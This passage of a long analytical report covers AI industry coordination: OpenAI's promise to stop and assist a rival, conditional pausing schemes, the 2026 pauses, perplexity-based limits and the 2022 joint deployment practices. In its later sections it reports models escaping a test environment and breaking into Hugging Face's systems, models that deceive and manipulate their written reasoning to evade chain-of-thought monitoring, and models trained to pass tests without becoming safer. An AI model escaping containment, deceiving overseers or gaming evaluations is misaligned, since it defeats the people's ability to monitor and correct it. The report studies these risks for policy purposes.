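
which means that q must be above 1/2. Below that, the leader rushes its tests just as it would if OpenAI had never made the promise.

OpenAI could make its promise more credible by signing a contract with a named rival, agreeing to a penalty, or letting an outside panel decide when the promise takes effect. It has relied on its reputation instead. According to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Altman said in December 2018 that OpenAI had made the Charter public so that people could hold the company to it. Employees who joined because of the mission might have more power than the public to hold the company to the promise, since they can leave.

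### What assisting would involve

Not For Private Gain's open letter suggested that OpenAI could offer its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American developer or the US government. Tech Brew goes further, describing the clause as a duty to donate OpenAI's resources to the rival. That is stronger than the Charter, which sets no minimum for "assisting".

A large transfer would be difficult. OpenAI cannot order its employees to work for another company, and many might prefer a third one. Its computing power is tied up in long contracts with cloud companies and chip makers. OpenAI would also have to decide whether to stop competing only on the most advanced research or to stop selling ChatGPT too, a choice that would matter a great deal to its investors.

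OpenAI's directors may have more legal freedom here than those of an ordinary company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed when OpenAI restructured, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for the promise, so the directors would have a good argument that the rule applies. A shareholder could reply that giving away billions of dollars' worth of computing power is a business decision. The Foundation would have to approve any sale of the company's material assets and notify California at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control.

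The Foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, which is part of what the promise to stop competing would require. But the agreement doesn't expressly give the committee power to make OpenAI help anyone else. Any agreement between two leading competitors that one will leave the field would also have to comply with antitrust law.

Bad relations between the companies are another obstacle. To Vima reports that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic, called his former employer "mendacious" in an internal post in 2026. At the time, OpenAI had just agreed to do classified work for the US Defense Department, while Anthropic was suing the government after losing the right to do business with the Pentagon. To agree to merge their work, the companies' leaders would have had to trust each other despite being on very bad terms, and they might also have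 needed the government's consent during the lawsuit.

OpenAI could much more easily give smaller kinds of help, such as lending people to test the rival's model, giving it spare computing power for safety research, or sharing its own records of failures. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, describes the clause in roughly this way, as "assisting other organizations to advance safety" instead of racing with them late in AGI development. This is OpenAI's clearest account of the clause outside the Charter. It is narrower than helping a rival build AGI, but it still includes the harder commitment to stop racing.

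### What happened to the promise, 2019 to 2023

When OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, it announced that investors and employees had all signed agreements putting its obligation to the Charter ahead of their own financial stakes. These agreements were probably the strongest legal support the clause ever had. A few weeks later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the goal was for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to be the one that built it.

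But the company's largest investor may have weakened the clause that same summer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They report that while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that allowed Microsoft to block any merger by OpenAI. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". When he confronted Altman, Altman denied the provision existed, and Amodei read it out to him. Altman told the reporters he doesn't remember this.

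Much of this story comes from Amodei, who now runs the company perhaps most likely to benefit from the clause. It is still plausible, because a large investor would normally want a say in mergers, but Amodei's 80% figure looks too high. A power to block mergers would have let Microsoft stop OpenAI from merging with a rival, the most complete form of assistance, but not from halting its own work or lending the rival people and chips.

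OpenAI and Anthropic once discussed a merger. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and soon afterwards approached Amodei. *Anthropic Goes It Alone* (Palazzolo) reports that the board raised a possible merger as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman as chief executive, and that the idea did not get very far. *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* (Drew) reports that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", according to Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was on the board.

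The clause probably played no part in the proposed merger. The board was looking for a new leader in a crisis, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it thought Anthropic was about to build AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then widely considered the best model in the world, so Anthropic could hardly have qualified as the project that came close to AGI first. The episode does show that some of the people involved were willing to consider a merger. It also shows how quickly such a plan can fail when staff and investors want something else, as Altman was back within five days.

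### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have lost control of it. *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* argued that OpenAI's "pursuit of leadership in the field" could inspire others to advance the mission. This argument is close to the Charter's section on technical leadership, but the proposal did not mention the promise to help a rival.

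Not For Private Gain's open letter of April 2025 asked the two attorneys general to preserve the clause. It also asked whether OpenAI thought its leading competitors were not aligned with the mission, and whether humanity would be in danger if one of them built AGI first. These are the right questions, because if OpenAI answers yes for every competitor, the clause can never apply.

The attorneys general allowed a revised plan in October 2025, with conditions. In its 27 October agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised that the new company would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a slightly stronger commitment, that the company will actually use those principles. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the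 Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but pointed out that the clause is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

The promise still has some legal force. California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. If OpenAI refused to help a rival that plainly qualified, the attorney general could argue that the company was not following its stated principles, but would have to persuade a judge that a phrase such as "value-aligned" has a definite meaning. The rival itself probably could not sue, because it is not a party to the agreement.

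OpenAI may also be able to change the text. The California agreement identifies the Charter by its address on OpenAI's own website. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of several listed changes, but changes to this Charter are not on the list. (The list includes the company's "Delaware charter", which is its certificate of incorporation.) California could answer that it relied on the wording as it stood in 2025, and the agreement contains a general statement that the state relied on what OpenAI had told it. As of December 2026, the Charter is still on OpenAI's website with the clause in full.

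Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* describes trial documents showing that OpenAI executives and directors held stakes in companies that do business with it. But the lawsuit was about whether the founders had used a charity for private profit, so the court had little reason to decide when OpenAI has to help a competitor.

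### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of its principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter or the promise to stop competing. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) pointed out the omission, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a broader shift in focus from the long-term risks of AGI to the economic and political effects of today's systems. Altman also called OpenAI's reluctance to release GPT-2 in full, which the policy team had hoped would set a norm, "a misplaced worry".

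He did write about working with competitors. "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone," he argued, and he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety or social problems "before proceeding further with our work".

In some ways this suits a close race better than the clause does. No developer has to be ahead, OpenAI does not have to pick a winner, and several developers could take part. It also starts from an unsolved problem, which developers might agree on more easily than a forecast about a rival. But Altman says only that he expects such periods, which is weaker than OpenAI's commitment to stop and assist. He does not say what would trigger one, and OpenAI could collaborate for a few months and then go back to racing. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published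 on 30 November 2026, continues in this direction by calling for shared limits.

OpenAI now has two published sets of principles. In 2025, it told two attorneys general that the Charter describes how it will carry out its mission. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) names the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not say whether the new list replaces the old one. The Charter is still online and the agreements are still in force, so the safest reading is that the promise stands but OpenAI no longer presents it as part of its plans.

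The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is separate from this promise and never required OpenAI to help a rival. It would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) reports that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman's principles came out.

### Has the trigger been met?

Statements by OpenAI's own leaders are some of the best evidence that the late stage has arrived. In January 2025 Altman predicted that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. If he still thinks so in January 2027, he will be giving AGI a better-than-even chance of being developed within two years. In June 2025 he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Farrow and Marantz say this was arguably the moment when, under the Charter, OpenAI might have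 stopped competing and started working with others.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disputes over safety, and in the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave their company the best grade it awarded for managing extreme risks. Anthropic's systems are also among the most capable. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that by April 2026 its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in other companies' software, and Anthropic was working with leading cybersecurity firms to fix them.

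These facts are not enough to trigger the clause, which applies only if a particular rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. Altman's forecasts were about AGI in general, and he may well have expected OpenAI to build it. Because OpenAI is about as strong as Anthropic, evidence that Anthropic is strong, or even that AGI is near, does not show that Anthropic will come close first. This is the weakest point in the case that the clause has been triggered, and it doesn't depend on how soon AGI will arrive.

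Many people also doubt that Anthropic deserves the description "safety-conscious". On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, and prominent scientists and executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that favour it.

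Anthropic began selling shares to the public the next day. It raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures. The organisers fairly call the signatories a "rare coalition" (Center for AI Safety, 2026, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*). They include Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the entrepreneur known online as Beff Jezos, who champions faster AI development, also signed (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

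People with such different views probably had different reasons for signing, and signing takes little effort. At least one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, runs his own AI company. The statement is evidence that Anthropic's reputation for safety is disputed, but it contains no new measurements of how dangerous the company's systems are.

It also doesn't compare Anthropic with OpenAI. The introduction describes Anthropic "and its rivals" as racing to build superintelligence, and singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. If taking part in that race disqualifies a developer, OpenAI would fail its own test, as would every other company near the front, and no company could benefit from the clause. OpenAI could avoid this by asking only whether the rival is careful enough that helping it would be safer than racing against it. Anthropic, which received only a D from the Future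 of Life Institute, might pass that test and still fail a stricter one.

Two of the signatories, the economist Oliver Hart and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, had also signed the open letter of April 2025 that asked the attorneys general to preserve OpenAI's promise. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want OpenAI to be ready to help a careful rival and also think that its main rival is not careful.

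OpenAI appears not to have said publicly whether it thinks Anthropic, or any other developer, could qualify. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose any information about how it would apply the clause. A useful answer would say who makes the forecast, what evidence they would accept from a rival, and what they would do if two or three developers were equally advanced. Without those details, OpenAI can keep the clause in its Charter indefinitely and never find that it applies.

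## Pausing on condition that rivals pause

Under its Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival in some circumstances. A conditional pause is more equal, since a developer offers to halt some of its work if its rivals do the same.

Suppose two developers are on course to build a system that neither knows how to control, and one is two months ahead. If the leader pauses alone for three months, its rival builds the system first, only two months later than the leader would have. If both pause for three months, the system arrives three months later and the leader is still ahead. A developer can therefore pause alone for about as long as its lead without losing its place, but for a longer pause it needs its rivals to pause too.

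In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a growing view that no lab could risk slowing down alone. An offer to pause if rivals do fails in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It can work in a stag hunt if trust is above the threshold worked out earlier, or in a repeated game if each developer can resume as soon as another cheats.

The developers have to agree on what triggers the pause, or each can keep waiting for a worse sign. Each needs a way to check that the others have stopped, because training happens in data centres that rivals cannot enter. They also need a rule for restarting, or the first company to declare itself ready gets a head start.

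### From a failed test to a restart

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed such an arrangement for frontier models, roughly those as capable as the best existing ones or more so. Suppose a new model turns out to be able to break into well-defended computer networks by itself. The scheme would work like this:

1. The developer or an outside auditor tests the model for dangerous abilities and finds this one.
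2. The developer stops training the model and doesn't release it. It also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers hear about the result from the developer, a public announcement or an auditor they share. They pause their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. The others take similar precautions where they need to.
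5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might require harder tests than the one that set off the pause.

Nobody can restrict access to a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Developers in the scheme would therefore have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how bad a test result must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but the experts may have disagreed about what counts as sufficient.

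A poorly chosen threshold is harmful when one model's failure stops every developer. If five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each model has a 2% chance of failing by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Developers could make false alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence of danger, but they would then miss more of the dangerous models.

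The paper describes four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Only the public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
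| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

A voluntary pause is the easiest kind to start and to abandon. A contract adds penalties, but a company may prefer to pay them. If pausing would cost a company $2 billion in sales and the penalty is $500 million, the company saves money by breaking the agreement. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest large penalties tied to revenue.

They think developers should eventually face a legal requirement, but consider a mutual auditor especially promising in the meantime. The auditor could tell every developer to pause, so the developers wouldn't need to discuss their plans with one another. Such discussions might breach antitrust law.

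Alaga and Schuett also consider how the scheme could go wrong. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, while one that is behind might want a pause so that it can catch up. Developers might also train models to pass the tests without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett propose secret test questions, openness about how the tests work, and protection for whistleblowers. Keeping the questions secret limits how open the tests can be, so an auditor would probably have to publish its methods but not the questions.

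Developers could also keep improving their methods during a pause and then make a sudden leap in capabilities when it ends. Pausing that research too may not be enough, because some safety research also makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause, but this would also slow the work that the pause is meant to make time for.

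### Company policies that depend on rivals

Companies also mention rivals in their own safety policies, but often as a reason to relax their requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's safeguards against severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a line Fortune (2025) quoted in its report on the criticism.

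OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Before changing its safeguards, it would confirm that a rival had released a system offering such help, and it would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also announce any change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, nevertheless thought the race to the bottom was speeding up.

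The conditions slow a decline in safeguards but don't rule it out. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at 9 on a ten-point scale and a rival releases a similar system with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could lower its own to 5 and still be more careful than the rival. Any other developer with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful company would largely set the standard for everyone. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met its conditions.

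Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included commitments to pause training and deployment of models that failed its assessments. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stop while others go ahead, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

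Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it thinks both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a leader can stop for a while without losing its place. But in a close race every developer can say it isn't clearly ahead, so the promise may not apply when it is most needed. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he understood the change, but worried that without fixed limits the danger could grow gradually without anyone raising an alarm.

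Anthropic also promised to at least match its competitors' safety efforts, so a careful rival could lead Anthropic to raise its standards. Neither company's policy includes an offer to stop if its competitors do.

### The pauses of summer 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic argued that humanity would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) later described this as a call for a global pause. Anthropic said that a global slowdown would probably be good, but wanting the option to pause is weaker than calling for a global pause.

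On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories came from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta and included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They signed as individuals and asked for the means to slow down if necessary, so the statement didn't commit any company to a pause.

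OpenAI soon had a reason to pause on its own. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In response, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restarted them one by one under stricter controls. On 7 August it determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the highest danger level in its framework.

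On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the other work on Astra. Smaller training runs and some Astra work continued. OpenAI did not announce a halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, or withdraw any products.

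OpenAI also introduced a precise trigger for small pauses. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

This was much of what Alaga and Schuett had proposed for a developer that finds a dangerous ability, but the other developers did not join in. Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's staff had mentioned slower testing at a conference early that month, but the company did not describe its two-week pause until it was over, too late for other developers to match it.

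Anthropic then paused training too, in connection with a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Fortune (2026) wrote on 2 September that the companies now seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while both reportedly prepared to go public. This competition could still raise standards. But each company paused after trouble with its own models, so the two pauses are poor evidence that one developer will stop because another does.

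OpenAI's pause also did not obviously slow its research as a whole. In mid-August the company ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Some of those experiments may have been about safety, but the figure still supports Alaga and Schuett's worry that a developer can pause one kind of training and continue to improve its methods.

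### The September essays

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He was particularly worried that OpenAI was losing its ability to check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. Newer models can do more without written reasoning and are better at manipulating it.

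Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. The best argument he saw for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. He said OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he did not think greatly speeding up such research was the right collective choice. Pachocki, who has considerable power over OpenAI's choices, was describing something close to a textbook collective action problem.

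Anthropic's chief executive published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, within days (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers have something useful to study. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, without better safeguards, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

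Amodei's plan began with Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators, which he wanted governments to require of its competitors too. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would help where the law prevented this. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He saw the evaluators as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. Only the first step was unconditional, and it let outsiders watch Anthropic's work without requiring the company to slow it.

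### Perplexity as a common measure

Developers that agree on a shared limit need a shared way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure on 22 November based on how well a model predicts text. A model splits text into tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A better predictor has a lower loss.

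OpenAI measures this loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. At those losses, a model gives the right token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 37% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%.

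Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. An example of such a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He outlined a trigger for pausing and a rule for resuming, but he did not say where the limit would be or how well the new kind of monitoring would have to work.

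Perplexity has a clear advantage over computing power as a measure. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow increasingly capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

But companies' scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.70 and about 0.54, and the second looks far more advanced. Measuring the loss per character would correct this, but only if both companies used the same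 passage.

Each company currently uses its own code. A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, for example by choosing test text that the models predict poorly. An auditor could reduce this problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

Kaplan raised a more basic objection on 4 December, when he published Anthropic's loss figures. If developers limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The difference comes from training done after pretraining, the stage that perplexity measures.

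Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models with published weights, capabilities at a given perplexity improved about 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would move staff and chips to work the limit didn't cover.

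The exchange did produce some openness. OpenAI published figures that it knew would help its competitors, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. This came closer to the step-by-step reciprocity that Askell and colleagues recommended than anything the companies did during the summer pauses.

### Limits and waiting periods

In an OpenAI essay on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for the industry. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They also reported that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost".

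A limit that rises only after a company has proved its safeguards can still delay the company, so the education researcher Stephen Downes was too harsh when he thought the principles amounted to having no limits. But the delay depends on who sets the limit and who judges the proof, and The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in the essay. If OpenAI does both, it can move the limit whenever it wants to continue.

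On the same day, Amodei announced two delays at Anthropic. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer.

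Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effects. A 14-day wait, if applied from now on, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue during the delay, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The estimates are very uncertain. Lifland favours a much longer slowdown but sees some value in practising a technique that developers may later need on a larger scale.

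Häggström (2026) was less generous in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had once compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Alaga and Schuett had considered the danger that investors would punish a developer for pausing, but that did not happen here. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have agreed with Häggström that the delay was small.

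### China and the companies' lobbying

Many people object that China would not pause. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this worry was overblown. They expected American pauses to be too short for Chinese companies to catch up, and export controls to limit those companies' access to advanced chips. They also believed that fear of punishment by the Communist Party gave Chinese companies less incentive to build frontier language models. This last argument has become much less convincing since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released strong models.

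Amodei and Lifland both take Chinese competition seriously but draw different conclusions. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the offer is serious. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

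The objection is strong against a long pause by American companies alone, but much weaker against a pause shorter than their lead or a conditional offer that lapses if China refuses. However, a government would have to make that offer and would need a way to detect secret training in another country.

Critics also complain that companies call for restraint while lobbying against rules that would impose it. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was calling for global regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to take safety precautions. Brockman, who signed the November essay with Altman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against many state AI laws.

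OpenAI has answered that such rules should be national instead of differing from state to state. A company can hold that view and still want strict limits, but it would be more convincing if it backed a particular national law that would slow its own work. Amodei has come closer to this by asking for mandatory testing and a government power to block both the release of a dangerous model and its training or use inside a company. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so it makes sense for the company to accept a longer delay required by law than it will adopt alone. Asking for the law also puts little burden on Anthropic until a legislature passes it.

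## The 2022 joint recommendation on deploying language models

On 2 June 2022, before developers argued about pausing, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs tried a milder form of cooperation. They published a short list of recommended practices for companies that deploy large language models, the programs that continue or answer text a user types.

All three companies sold access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends text to the provider's computers and gets the model's output back, while the model stays with the provider. The provider can therefore watch for misuse and cut a customer off, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for choosing an API in 2020. The list came out almost six months before ChatGPT, so people mostly came across these models inside another firm's product, such as a copywriting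 tool.

### What the companies had learned

OpenAI opened its API as a private beta in June 2020 and reviewed every application before it could go live. In August 2021, AI21 Labs, a company in Tel Aviv, released Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model slightly larger than GPT-3. "Unlike OpenAI's GPT-3, this approach is open to everyone," the company announced. But it still capped how much text people could generate during the trial and checked every application for a custom model by hand. Its co-chief executive said these measures would limit harms that had "plagued others".

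Cohere, based in Toronto, joined them on 15 November 2021, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rival Cohere launches language model API* (2021) introduced it as a competitor. Three days later OpenAI (2021) dropped its waiting list, giving developers in supported countries immediate access. OpenAI credited better safeguards, and it kept its review of applications. It probably took longer than three days to make this decision, so the timing doesn't show that Cohere forced it. But by then the companies were competing over how strictly to screen customers, which was also a safety question.

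*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which Miles Brundage and seven OpenAI colleagues wrote in March 2022, describes what went wrong in the first two years. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware. It stopped hundreds of people and groups who tried to misuse GPT-3, but many were using it for other things, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies.

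As an early safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of generated text because propagandists had previously written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

The post also returned to the argument about races. Customers much preferred models trained to follow instructions, which were also less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text, so some safety work also helped the business. OpenAI warned that this wouldn't always be true, because more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate and the delay costs money. It added that it was discussing many of these issues with other companies that deployed language models. Three months later, two of those companies signed the joint recommendation with OpenAI.

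### Prohibiting misuse

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) lists the recommendation's seven practices under three headings. The first is for providers to publish rules that forbid material harm, including spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The rules should also name the areas where customers need extra scrutiny and ban unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics like race or religion.

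A rule against "material harm" is hard for a customer to apply, so a provider has to write more exact rules. AI21 Labs' *Responsible use* forbids customers from automatically posting generated text on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. A customer may build a bot for a seven-person office chat, but a human must check each tweet from a Twitter bot.

Providers should also enforce their rules. The text suggests rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch, and monitoring for unusual activity.

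A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can make in a given time. At 6,000 requests a minute, a spammer can generate a million fake product reviews in less than three hours, and the reviews may be online before anyone at the provider notices. At 60 a minute, the job takes nearly 12 days, which gives the monitoring staff a reasonable chance of noticing. The spammer can open more accounts, so the provider also has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. OpenAI found that rate limits also helped honest customers control their spending.

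To get approval, a customer described its app in a form before launch, and OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, further questions or a refusal. An app needed approval once it served the model's output to more than five people, according to a reply to Cents, a user of OpenAI's developer forum. Reviewers asked who would use the app, how the customer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. An app that only summarises a firm's own contracts is much easier to approve than a website that writes anything a visitor asks for, in any quantity, because a spammer could use the website as easily as a student could.

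### Reducing unintentional harm

Under the next heading, the joint recommendation says providers should evaluate their models thoroughly, reduce sources of bias in the training text, and use techniques such as learning from human feedback. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.

To test a model for bias, a provider might give it the same unfinished story a thousand times, changing only the main character's religion, and count how often that character turns violent. This is more informative than many of the academic tests that existed in 2022. OpenAI had complained in March that some of those tests used multiple-choice questions. A model can pick the inoffensive option every time and still write an offensive story when a user asks for one.

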